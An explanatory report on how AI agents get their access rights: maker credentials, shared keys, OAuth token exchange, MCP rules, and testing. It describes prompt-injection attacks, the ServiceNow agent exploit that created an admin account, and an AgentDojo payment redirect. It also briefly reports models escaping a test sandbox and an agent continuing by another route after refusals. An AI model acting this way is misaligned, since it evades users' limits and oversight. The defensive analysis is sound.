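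### Maker credentials in Copilot Studio

People who are not software developers often use Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no code. An employee might build an agent that looks up IT requests, connect it under their own account and share it with the department. Everyone who uses the agent then inherits that employee's permissions, including any access to sensitive data. Microsoft lists this among ten common misconfigurations.

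Makers sometimes deliberately run an agent on their own credentials for every user. Duffy (2026), posting on a Microsoft support forum, wanted colleagues to get answers through an agent from ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests. Duffy had read-only access, considered that sufficient and needed the agent to use it for everyone. Switching the tool to "maker-provided credentials" worked. That may have been harmless if the colleagues were entitled to the data. But Duffy had in effect decided who could read ServiceNow, which its administrator would normally decide, and ServiceNow could not distinguish one colleague's requests from another's.

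What Microsoft's default is depends on which setting one means:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| The credential that a newly added tool uses | The end user's, though Microsoft also calls maker authentication the default of "certain tools" |
| The choices that an administrator leaves open to makers | Both end-user and maker credentials |

The second default, described in Microsoft's documentation, applies to the control that lets administrators forbid maker credentials. According to a copy of Microsoft's notice published by itelio, the control was due for general release on 25 August 2026 and would be off by default. A maker who picks maker credentials gets a warning from an automatic security scan but can go ahead unless an administrator has turned on the control.

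Forbidding maker credentials immediately makes all tools in the affected environment (a container for agents and their data) require the end user's credentials, even in existing agents. Users have to sign in to each connected service, and agents that run on a schedule fail because nobody is there to sign in. If the sales company had built its assistant in Copilot Studio, the block would protect the daytime job but break the nightly summary. Because the policy applies to a whole environment, the company could put the two jobs in separate environments and forbid maker credentials only in the one that representatives use.

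An administrator can first look for existing cases with Microsoft's ready-made searches, which cover published agents that use their author's authentication and MCP tools that run with maker credentials. Another search finds dormant connections of this type, which matter because a forgotten agent can still act with its maker's permissions when somebody calls it.

### What organisations report about their own agents

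Several surveys from 2026 asked organisations how their agents get access, and most of the sponsors sell a remedy:

- Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports on 228 IT and security professionals whom the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed online in January. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.
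- Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published results from another 285 professionals, surveyed in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, also an access management company, had the same role.
- VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* covers 107 self-selected respondents in June, from organisations with more than 100 employees.
- SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for the security company Cequence. SecurityBrief UK adds that they worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

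| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baron | A shared or generic service account represents the agent (several answers possible) | 43% |
| Baron | The agent operates under a human user's identity (several answers possible) | 31% |
| Baron | The requesting human's permissions typically determine the agent's access | 23% |
| Baron | A shared or generic account typically determines the agent's access | 11% |
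| Cloud Security Alliance | They "use or plan to use" static API keys | 44% |
| VentureBeat | At least some of their agents share credentials | 69% |
| SecureWorld | Agents get the full permissions of whoever deployed them | 11% |
| SecureWorld | Agents share or inherit credentials from human or service accounts | 3% |

Surveys found that 3%, 11%, 43% or 69% of organisations have agents with shared credentials, and much of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. VentureBeat counted an organisation if any of its agents shared a credential. Baron's 43% comes from a question that allowed several answers, while the shares for the question behind the 11% add up to about 100%, so respondents probably had to pick one. In the Cequence survey, 32% of respondents chose a separate answer, that they required individual identities but didn't enforce this consistently. Many of those organisations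 presumably have shared credentials too.

Baron's 31% has a more important ambiguity, because an agent that operates "under a human user's identity" could have a delegated token for the person asking, that person's password, or its maker's credential, which expose very different things. The 23% comes closest to measuring delegation, but it doesn't show whether the database or the model applies the requesting user's permissions.

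Retellings tend to be less accurate than the surveys. Strata's own article reports that 44% use static API keys, leaving out the survey's words "or plan to use". Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the press release for Baron's survey, bases its headline on the 68% who didn't answer that they could distinguish agents from humans "very clearly", which would include anyone who could do so fairly clearly. Akeyless, which sells storage for secrets, found that every organisation in its own survey used some persistent credential with its agents. It counted OAuth tokens as persistent, so this could have included organisations that used only delegated user tokens.

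VentureBeat also found that among organisations with any credential sharing, 47 of 74 (63.5%) had had an agent security incident or a near miss, compared with 9 of 22 (40.9%) where every agent had its own identity. VentureBeat says the gap "suggests significance". By a standard test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. About 34 respondents said every agent had its own identity, but roughly a dozen of them apparently also ticked an answer about shared credentials, which would explain why the second group has only 22.

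Surveys like these can show that many security staff know of shared credentials in their own organisation, which they have little reason to invent. They can't show what share of agents or requests is affected, or whether a given credential suited its job. Respondents also can't report what they don't know about, such as an employee switching one tool to maker credentials. In the Cequence survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents access limited to their task.

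### The two-user test

A company can find out whose authority its own agent uses by having two people with different permissions ask it the same question. Microsoft's documentation supplies a suitable pass condition, which is that each user gets only what their own account allows. With the owner's permission, the test runs as follows:

1. Create two test accounts, A and B, and two invented customers. Only A may see customer 9001, and only B may see customer 9002. Neither account should belong to the agent's maker or to an administrator.
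2. Look up both customers with both accounts directly in the sales software, without the agent, and confirm that the permissions work as intended.
3. Have A ask the assistant when customer 9001's contract runs out. Then have B ask the same question in a new session.
4. Repeat this with customer 9002, and let B ask first. If the assistant stores earlier answers and reuses them for other people, one order may reveal it and the other not.
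5. Have both ask a question that covers many records, such as how many customers there are.
6. Find each request in the tool server's log and note which identity it ran under.

Under a delegated user token, the log for step 3 might look like this:

```text
09:14:02 get_customer id=9001 user=rep-a client=sales-assistant result=ok
09:15:40 get_customer id=9001 user=rep-b client=sales-assistant result=denied
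```

With the shared key, it would look like this:

```text
09:14:02 get_customer id=9001 user=sales-assistant result=ok
09:15:40 get_customer id=9001 user=sales-assistant result=ok
```

The log matters more than the assistant's answers because it shows which records the tool server returned. In the second case, the log shows that the server returned the record, but the model may still have told B that it couldn't help, and a tester who read only the chat would have passed the assistant. The log entry should name the agent as well as the user, because otherwise nobody can tell the assistant's queries from those the representative made directly.

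| Answers | Identity in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each user gets only their own customer | Each user's own | Pass |
| Each user gets only their own customer | The same service account for both | Find the filter. It fails if the model does the filtering |
| Both users get both customers | The same service account for both | Fail, shared service credential |
| Both users get both customers | One employee's name for both | Fail, probably a maker credential |
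| Both users get both customers | Each user's own | Fail. The server identifies users but doesn't limit them, or the answers came from stored data |

For the second row, the tester can use the credential that the platform uses for A to request customer 9002's record directly from the tool server. If the server returns the record, the limit exists only in the vendor's platform or in the model.

The database log often doesn't show which user made a request, because the tool server logs in with the same password for everybody. If no log records the user, the tester can still judge the answers and the direct request, but should report the missing identity as a separate finding.

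Stored copies need a separate test. The nightly summary rightly covers all 5,000 records, but the company may save it in a folder that the assistant searches during the day. A representative could then learn about a colleague's customers from the summary, even though every live database request carried the right token. To check for this, the tester adds a distinctive made-up fact to customer 9002's record, waits for the next summary, and has A ask the assistant about that fact.

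## Carrying a user's authority across several services

A delegated user token carries a representative's identity as far as the tool server, but the data is often in another service that the tool server must call. Suppose the sales company keeps its contracts in a separate service, `contracts.example.com`, which another team runs. When representative A asks when a customer's contract expires, the assistant calls the tool server, which has to call the contracts service.

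The contracts service should return only the contracts of A's 100 customers, so it has to identify A as the user behind the request. A's token isn't enough for this because the authorization server issued it for the tool server, and a service that accepts tokens meant for other services is open to a simple attack (described below).

### Three ways to pass the user on

AWS's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* compares three designs, using a travel booking agent that serves two companies. Applied to the sales company, they are:

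- The tool server asserts A's name. It logs in to the contracts service with its own key and adds a header such as `X-User: rep-a`.
- The tool server forwards A's token unchanged.
- The tool server exchanges A's token. The authorization server issues a new token that still identifies A but works only at the contracts service.

In the first design, the contracts service can verify the key, which shows that the tool server is calling, but it can't verify the name in the header, which is only text. Anyone who copies the key can read every contract by changing the name. The key therefore gives the same access as a shared service credential, although the log now contains 50 names and looks much more trustworthy.

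| Design | What an intruder on the tool server can read | What an intruder on the contracts service gains elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted name | Every contract, at any time | Nothing, unless someone reused the key |
| Forwarded token | Contracts of representatives whose tokens arrive | Access to the tool server as each of those representatives |
| Exchanged token | Contracts of representatives whose tokens arrive | Nothing, if every service checks that tokens are meant for it |

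AWS considers only the exchange correct, but its list omits a fourth design, the second login that the calendar server used. This also preserves the user's identity, and it works with services that don't support exchange. However, each representative has to approve each service, and the tool server stores everyone's tokens. When AWS launched its own exchange feature, the main benefit it advertised was avoiding those repeated approvals (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange*, 2026).

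AWS also accepts forwarding for an agent that serves a single company, if the token's audience already matches the service that receives it. When the agent calls that service directly, this is ordinary token use. Forwarding becomes a problem when a tool server between them passes on a token that was issued for the tool server itself.

### A token exchange, step by step

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the exchange. (The document is also known as RFC 8693.) The tokens are often JSON Web Tokens, or JWTs, which consist of fields called claims and the issuer's signature. For A's question, the exchange runs as follows:

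1. The tool server receives A's token and checks its signature, expiry and audience.
2. The tool server sends the token to the authorization server, along with a token of its own, and names the service that it wants to call.
3. The authorization server authenticates the tool server, validates both tokens and decides whether the tool server may act for A. A's token can contain a `may_act` claim that names a permitted actor, but the rest of the policy is up to whoever runs the authorization server.
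4. The authorization server issues a new token for the contracts service.
5. The tool server calls the contracts service with the new token. The contracts service validates it and applies A's limits.

Without the encoding that the form needs, the request in step 2 looks like this:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Authorization: Basic TOOL-SERVER-ID-AND-SECRET

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
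&subject_token=TOKEN-OF-REPRESENTATIVE-A
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=TOKEN-OF-THE-TOOL-SERVER
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&resource=https://contracts.example.com
&scope=contracts:read
```

The new token, once decoded, contains:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "rep-a",
  "act": { "sub": "tool-server" },
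  "aud": "https://contracts.example.com",
  "scope": "contracts:read",
  "exp": 1796462340
}
```

| Claim | Meaning | A's original token | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Subject: whose authority the token carries | `rep-a` | `rep-a` |
| `act` | Actor: who is using that authority | None | `tool-server` |
| `aud` | Audience: where the token works | Tool server | Contracts service |
| `scope` | Permitted kinds of action | `customers:read contracts:read` | `contracts:read` |
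| `exp` | Expiry, in seconds since 1970 | 10:00 | 09:19 |

The authorization server should require the tool server's credentials in step 2. Otherwise, anyone who steals A's token can exchange it for tokens to other services.

RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. A single request can also name several services and several scopes, in which case it covers every scope at every service. With two scopes and two services, the request covers four combinations, though the tool server may need only two. Separate exchanges avoid requesting the combinations it doesn't need.

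AWS had another problem with scopes when it built its example on Okta, a login provider. A user with read-only rights received a token whose scopes allowed both reading and writing bookings, because during an exchange Okta grants the scopes the calling program requests without filtering them by the user's groups. AWS worked around this by adding a claim, `authorized_scopes`, which Okta calculates from the user's groups. The booking service checks this claim before it writes anything. If a developer copied the design but checked only the ordinary scopes, read-only users could change bookings.

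Revoking the old token doesn't automatically revoke the new one either. Jones and colleagues treat the exchange as a one-time event and make passing on a revocation optional. If the company revokes A's token at 09:15, the new token in the example still works until 09:19. With three exchanges in a row and tokens that last an hour, access could continue for up to three hours, unless the authorization server stops each token from outlasting the one before it.

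AWS describes an exchanged token as "cryptographically scoped to a single downstream call", but its sample token is valid for an hour, and nothing in it limits the number of calls. The sample token in RFC 8693 is valid for one minute.

### Impersonation and delegation

Under impersonation, the new token identifies only A, so the contracts service can't distinguish the tool server from A and logs only A's name. Under delegation, the token identifies both A and the tool server, so the log can show that the tool server read the contract on A's behalf. If an agent reads 100 contracts in a minute, an investigator who sees only A's name in the log might well suspect A.

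According to RFC 8693, delegation is possible only if the request includes the actor's token as well as the subject token. Even then, the authorization server decides whether to include the actor in the issued token, so a tester has to look at that token.

The request in AWS's example contains no actor token, which would make it impersonation under RFC 8693. But Okta records the program that made the exchange in a claim of its own, `cid`, so the service can still tell that a program was involved. AWS promises in its launch notice that the new token carries the identities of both the user and the agent. In the sample, though, `cid` changes from the travel agent's client to AgentCore Delegate, a client that belongs to the platform's exchange service. If two agents used the same delegate, the booking service couldn't tell from this token which one had acted.

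AWS recommends deciding access by the subject and using the actor for logs and rate limits. RFC 8693 lets a service consider both when deciding access, which seems better for agents. The contracts service could then let A change a contract in the company's own software but, through the tool server, only read it.

### Checking the audience

Suppose the assistant also uses a travel server that another firm runs, and `login.example.com` issues the tokens for both servers. An attack could go like this:

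1. A books a train, so the assistant sends the travel server a token for A.
2. Somebody at the travel firm copies the token and sends it to `tools.example.com`.
3. The signature is genuine, the token hasn't expired and the user is A. If the tool server checks nothing else, the stranger can read A's 100 records.

The audience claim prevents this because it contains the travel server's address, so the tool server can refuse the token. For this to work, the client has to send the authorization server the address where it intends to use the token. It does so in the `resource` parameter, which RFC 8707 calls a resource indicator. Model Context Protocol requires clients to include this parameter in both the login and token requests.

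Some authorization servers don't support the parameter and may issue tokens with a broad audience or no audience at all. The tool server then needs another way to check that a token is meant for it. If it has no other way, the MCP rules require it to reject the token.

In AWS's example, someone presents a token for one company's booking service to the other company's booking service. The second service's gateway rejects it with status 401 before any application code runs. AWS calls this boundary cryptographic, which is only partly right. The signature stops an attacker from altering the token's audience, but the gateway still has to compare that audience with its own setting. The signature doesn't protect a service that skips this comparison.

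### Why MCP forbids token passthrough

Token passthrough combines two faults. The tool server accepts a token without checking that it was the intended recipient, and then sends the same token to the next service. Model Context Protocol forbids it for several reasons:

- Clients can get around rate limits and other controls that depend on the audience.
- The tool server may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the next service's log may attribute requests to the wrong program.
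- Someone with a stolen token can use the tool server as a proxy to extract data.
- If several services accept one token, an attacker who breaks into any of them can use it at the others.

A developer might try to make passthrough legitimate by requesting one token with two audiences, the tool server and the contracts service. Both audience checks would then pass, but MCP still forbids the tool server from forwarding the token. Otherwise, an intruder on the contracts service could use A's token on the tool server to read customer records.

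A load balancer that forwards a request to the tool server with its token unchanged isn't doing token passthrough, because the token stops at the service it was meant for.

### ServiceNow: an email address as proof of identity

A flaw in ServiceNow, the system for managing IT requests, shows the danger of relying on an asserted identity. Someone with no account could act as any user of an affected system by supplying that user's email address. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025.

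ServiceNow has an interface through which outside programs can pass on messages from users. Its connections for outside AI agents authenticated the program with a fixed secret that ServiceNow had shipped to all its customers. They then identified the user by email address, without asking the user to log in or confirm anything. An attacker who knew the secret could therefore pose as a trusted program and claim to be passing on messages from an administrator.

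Costello considered the impersonation fairly minor by itself, because ServiceNow sent its replies to an address that the attacker didn't control. It became serious when combined with ServiceNow's own AI agents. In Costello's demonstration, the attacker, posing as an administrator, had one of these agents create a new account and give it full administrator rights.

That agent was set to ask for confirmation before each change. The attacker couldn't see the question, but could wait about ten seconds and then approve it under the same false identity. A confirmation step adds little security if the system doesn't verify who is confirming.

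In the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), ServiceNow confirms that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The flaw's severity score is 9.3 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of January 2026. ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts in October 2025, but customers who run their own had to install an update.

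As an immediate fix, ServiceNow changed the secrets and removed the powerful agent. A different secret for each customer would have limited the damage from one leak, but anyone who obtained a customer's secret could still have chosen which user to impersonate. Costello therefore recommends multi-factor authentication whenever an outside identity is linked to an account. Token exchange would also have required the attacker to have a valid token for the administrator as well as the program's secret.

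### Enterprise-managed authorisation

Employees log in to their work applications through their company's identity provider. An extension to the Model Context Protocol, declared stable in June 2026, lets the identity provider control which tool servers an employee's agent may use. Without the extension, every employee has to authorise every server separately, and the security team has no central record of who connected what.

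Suppose representative A wants the assistant to use a project tracker that belongs to another company and has its own authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the flow:

1. A logs in to the assistant's platform through the sales company's identity provider. The platform receives an ID token, a signed statement of who A is.
2. The platform trades the ID token for an identity assertion grant (ID-JAG). Before issuing it, the identity provider checks the company's policy, such as whether A's group may use the tracker.
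3. The platform presents the grant to the tracker's authorization server, which validates it and issues an access token.
4. The platform calls the tracker's tool server with the access token.

The user sees no consent page for the tracker. The second step is a token exchange under RFC 8693, and each token has an audience, the service meant to accept it. The ID token is meant for the platform, so the platform can't pass it directly to the tracker. The grant is meant for the tracker's authorization server and doesn't work at the tool server. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) also lets the tracker's authorization server refuse a grant or issue fewer permissions.

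Like the ServiceNow connections, this flow identifies the user to a service without the user logging in there, but here the identity provider has authenticated A and signed the result. The tracker still has to match the grant to an account. The MCP documentation advises using the identity provider's permanent identifier for this, and email only for accounts that existed before the extension was set up. Matching by email could still connect a new employee to a former employee's account if the company reuses the address.

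Model Context Protocol also says that revoking an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect immediately. This is true of new grants, but an access token that the tracker has already issued may work until it expires, unless something else causes the tracker to cancel it, because the platform doesn't contact the identity provider for each tool call. For the same reason, the identity provider controls whether A may connect and with which scopes, but it doesn't review what the agent later does in the tracker.

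Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code support it on the client side, and the first servers to support it included those of Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear. It is never on by default, so a company can't assume that a product uses it just because the product supports it.

### What remains unsettled in long chains

Some chains are much longer than the sales company's. Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, a vendor's account of a design Uber published in May 2026, describes an agent that calls a second agent, which calls an MCP gateway, with a token exchange at every hop.

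RFC 8693 can record such a chain by nesting one actor inside another. If the authorization server kept the sales assistant in the record, the new token would contain:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "tool-server",
  "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one. Earlier actors are "informational only", and a service must not use them to decide access. So if an experimental agent started a request, the contracts service can't refuse it for that reason under this standard. The authorization server would have to refuse the exchange instead.

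The contracts service also can't tell whether the list is complete, because only the last issuer signs the token. If that issuer left out the sales assistant, nothing in the token would reveal the omission. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving or validating such a list. They propose six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the list each service can see. A company may have good reason not to show its internal services to every outside partner.

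*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic inconsistency in how different kinds of token represent agents. The draft gives each claim one meaning: `client_id` identifies the registered software, `sub` identifies whoever authorised the action, and `act.sub` identifies whoever carries it out. This would help in AWS's example, where anyone searching logs from several login providers has to know that Okta's `cid` serves the same purpose as `act`.

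CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* argues that OAuth tokens have no standard place to record the agent's particular task, the user and the relationship between them. The `act` claim already covers much of this, because it lets a token identify both a user and an agent, but the relationship is harder to record. In CrowdStrike's example, an agent that handles personnel cases has general access to salaries but should see only the salary of the employee whose case is open. That employee may never have delegated anything to the agent, so a token that names the employee as the source of the agent's authority would be misleading.

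The standards are at different stages. The IETF began its final public review of a method for crossing company boundaries in April 2026 (IESG, *Last Call*, 2026). *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes repeating the same protocol at each boundary, and the identity assertion grant is a specialised version of it. The grant was still a working group draft as of its May revision, although MCP had built a "stable" extension on it by June. The proposals by Prasad and colleagues and by McGuinness were individual drafts. A company that builds a long chain now will probably depend on its vendor's conventions and have to change them later.

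### The token inspection check

The tester needs permission from the owners of every service involved, a test account for A and an invented customer whom A may see. A test copy of the system is preferable, because the tester has to capture working tokens. The tester should decode them on their own machine, since pasting a live token into a website gives it away. For a JWT saved in `token.txt`, this command prints the claims:

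```sh
python3 -c 'import sys,base64,json
p = sys.stdin.read().strip().split(".")[1]
p += "=" * (-len(p) % 4)
print(json.dumps(json.loads(base64.urlsafe_b64decode(p)), indent=2))' < token.txt
```

The command doesn't verify the signature, so it shows what a token contains but not whether it is genuine. Some tokens are random strings with nothing to decode. If the authorization server supports introspection, the tester can use it to look up their details.

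1. Ask the assistant about the invented customer's contract as A, and capture the token at each hop.
2. Compare the claims with the expected values below.
3. Repeat the question as a user with fewer permissions. Find out which claim limits that user, and confirm that the contracts service enforces it.
4. Call the contracts service directly with the token meant for it, and confirm that this works.
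5. Make the same call with A's token for the tool server, before it expires. Then try the reverse, and send the contracts token to the tool server.
6. Repeat step 4 with a header that names representative B, if the service reads such a header, and request a contract that only B may see.

| Hop | Audience | Subject | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to tool server | Tool server | `rep-a` | Sales assistant, usually in `client_id` |
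| Tool server to contracts service | Contracts service | `rep-a` | Tool server, in `act` or the provider's equivalent |

Where possible, the tokens in step 5 should carry enough scope for the call. Otherwise, a service could reject them for insufficient scope, which would hide a missing audience check.

| What the tester finds | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected claims at both hops, and every misplaced token gets a 401 | Pass |
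| The same token at both hops | Fail, token passthrough |
| The tool server as subject at the second hop | Fail for a user's request, because A's authority has been lost |
| A as subject but no actor | Finding, impersonation |
| A service accepts a token meant for the other | Fail, no audience validation |
| The header gives access to B's contract | Fail, asserted identity |

A tool server may store exchanged tokens to save time, and a bug there could give B one of A's tokens. The tester checks for this by having A and B ask questions in quick succession and reading the subject of each token at the second hop. Finally, the tester revokes A's access and repeats step 4 every minute until the contracts service refuses. The company can then compare the measured delay with how quickly it expects to cut off someone who leaves.

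## When a delegated user token is the right choice, and when it is not

A delegated user token limits the sales assistant to 100 records when representative A is asking, and token exchange can carry that limit to other services. This takes more work than a shared key, because every user has to log in and every service has to check who the user is. The argument for doing it anyway has three premises:

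1. Attackers can mislead an agent.
2. The service that holds the data enforces limits more reliably than the model does.
3. The user's own permissions are a suitable ceiling for what the agent does at that user's request.

If all three premises are true, a request made for a user should carry only that user's authority. The third premise is the weakest.

### Misled agents, and services that don't check the user

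*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four language models on 100 ordinary requests, each combined in turn with five injected instructions. On average, the attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases when the agent chose each step as it went, and in 79.05% when it wrote a plan first. The attacks were carefully crafted, and newer models may well resist more of them. But the premise holds even if attacks succeed only occasionally, because attackers can keep trying.

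The second premise holds only if the service, or the authorization server that issues its tokens, checks what the user is allowed to do. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes a test on a salary server with three permissions: reading one's own salary, reading everyone's, and changing anyone's pay. An engineer was entitled only to the first. The agent also requested the second through ordinary token exchange, and received a token that named the engineer as its subject and allowed the agent to read every salary in the company. When Okta registered the agent in its product for agent identities and used the identity assertion grant, the authorization server refused the same request.

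Okta, which sells identity products for agents, concludes that an agent needs its own identity. A simpler reading is that only the second set-up compared the requested permissions with the engineer's entitlements. An authorization server that made this comparison during ordinary token exchange would also have refused the request. So would a salary server that looked up the engineer's rights itself.

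Enforcement outside the model can fail too. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the proxy that was the environment's only way out. But engineers can find and fix such a flaw, and the fix works whatever text the model reads.

### Users who may do more than the task needs

The chief financial officer in Okta's test was entitled to all three permissions, and the agent got all three under both set-ups. An instruction hidden in a document could then lead the agent to change anyone's pay, and every check on the token would pass.

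The attack often uses the same tool as the user's task. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the monthly rent payment. The planted instructions are to redirect another regular payment to the attacker. Both changes go through `update_scheduled_transaction`, and the user is entitled to make either, so delegation protects other people's data from a user's agent much better than it protects the user.

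One remedy is to give the agent a ceiling of its own. If $P(a)$ is everything that the company lets agent $a$ access, whoever is using it, the reach of a request becomes

$$P(u) \cap P(a) \cap \text{scope}$$

Suppose the head of sales can read and change all 5,000 records, but the company lets the assistant only read them. A planted instruction could then no longer make the assistant change a record, but it could still make it read all 5,000. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, suggests credentials that work for a fixed number of operations. If the assistant's credential covered 20 single-record lookups, a planted instruction could expose at most 20 records in a session, even when the assistant was working for the head of sales.

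The ceiling $P(a)$ stays the same until an administrator changes it, whereas the client requests a scope each time, and a careless developer may request too much. The ceiling is somewhat inconvenient, because the head of sales now has to open the sales software to change a record.

### Scopes too coarse for the task

A narrow scope would also help, but many services don't offer one. In an example from *AC4A* (2026), a user who wants an agent to create one calendar event has to grant access to the whole calendar interface, which also lets the agent read and change existing events. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces this to the design of OAuth. A scope covers a kind of operation, such as sending money, while a task implies one particular operation, with a specific recipient and amount. The paper proposes deriving permission for that operation from the user's request. One weakness of this approach,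 noted in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), is that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for more than the user intended.

The advice to request the narrowest scope can be ambiguous. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish and found tasks with two minimal permissions, neither of which includes the other. For example, one permission might allow reading every file, and another reading and changing the files in one folder. The developer then has to decide which unneeded access is less dangerous.

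Zitadel's *AI Agent Identity* discusses Google Drive, which has no scope for "these three folders". An employee who grants an agent read access to Drive gives it every file the employee can reach, including files the employee has forgotten about. Google does offer a scope for files that the user picks one by one. For other tasks, Zitadel describes two designs:

- The agent has its own Google account, and the company shares only the three folders with it.
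- A connector run by the company holds the employee's authority and checks each call against a record of what the employee approved.

In the first design, the agent's own account gives it less access than the employee's delegated token would, so delegation doesn't always limit access more. But everyone who uses the agent can read those three folders through it, which is fine only if they are all allowed to read them.

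### Approvals that nobody reads

An OAuth login asks the user for approval once per service, which most people can tolerate. Approving each of an agent's actions is much harder. In an example from South, an analyst tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, and the agent makes hundreds of calls within seconds.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example by showing a command that ran a script but not what the script would do. Some reports involved both. The sample contains only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often approval prevents harm.

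Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several requests from an agent. The agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit those refusals had set.

Companies should therefore require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo, a practice often called step-up approval, and let fixed rules handle the rest. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The approval request should also reach the user outside the agent. An OpenID standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) sends it to the user's own device, so the user can answer later and the agent can't answer for them.

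### Logs that name only the user

If a delegated token looks exactly like the user's own, someone reading the log can't tell whether the user or the agent acted. Recording both identities solves this, for instance with the actor field in an exchanged token.

A company should check what its logs contain, because vendors use the word "delegation" loosely. Zitadel recommends that agents always use delegation and never impersonation, but admits that its current product doesn't separate the two and logs a "User impersonated" event.

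### What narrower limits prevent, and what they cost

Several 2026 experiments measured limits that depend on the task. None compared a delegated token with a shared key, so they are mainly evidence about the third premise and about how much a company gains by giving an agent fewer permissions than the user has.

Alhindi ran agents on seL4, a small operating system kernel with mathematical proofs of its security, and used the kernel to restrict which functions each agent could call. For each AgentDojo task, the agent got only the functions that the benchmark's reference solution uses. Over 249 attack cases, each run three times, the attack success rate fell from 48% to 7%. The kernel blocked all 2,095 of the misled model's attempts to call functions it didn't have.

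In a harsher test, a script replaced the model and made every call the attacker needed. The limits still blocked 73% of attacks. In both tests, every attack that got through used only functions that the task required. In the test with the model, about half of these attacks used `send_money`, which the agent had for paying a bill, to send money to the attacker.

Without an attack, the share of completed tasks fell from 68% to 58%. Alhindi reports that this drop wasn't statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of that size. The limits were also a best case, because a real developer doesn't know the solution in advance. The experiment used only one model, the rather old GPT-4o mini.

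Sharma and colleagues tested finer limits. For each of 97 AgentDojo tasks, they generated calls that the task didn't need, and asked each defence whether it would allow them. Their main score is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{total weight of the unneeded calls allowed}}{\text{total weight of the unneeded calls offered}}$$

where the weight runs from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment. A list of permitted tool names had a leakage of 0.355. A list of the exact inputs in the reference solution brought this down to 0.002, though no real defence could know those inputs beforehand. With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, the five real defences did as follows:

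| Defence | How it decides | Leakage | Change in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | 0.081 | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | Code tracks where each input came from | 0.090 | −21.6 points |
| Progent | A model writes rules for tools and inputs, and updates them during the task | 0.103 | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | A model writes the permissions once per task | 0.111 | −35.1 points |
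| Claude Code's Auto mode | A model judges each call | 0.301 | −3.4 points |

Progent and AC4A leaked about equally, but Progent lost no tasks while AC4A lost more than a third of them. So tight limits don't have to prevent an agent from completing tasks, but a company can't assume that a particular product's limits won't. Sharma also co-wrote AC4A, which makes its poor result more credible. The leakage scores are less reliable than the task counts, because the benchmark's own rules confirmed only 27% of the labels that mark a call as needed or unneeded. Auto mode's score is also based on a smaller set of calls.

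The comparison closest to delegation is in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026). An employee's permissions usually follow from their role, so Noyan compared limits by role with limits by task, using an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. Compared with giving an agent all 15, limiting it by department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions. Adding a classifier that predicted the necessary permissions from the task description raised this to 84.4%.

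However, 23% of the test tasks lacked a permission they needed, and the 84.4% figure includes those wrongly removed permissions as gains. Noyan had decided beforehand that more than 10% would be too many for real use. The tasks were synthetic and nobody attacked the system. An attacker who could change the task description could get the classifier to grant more permissions.

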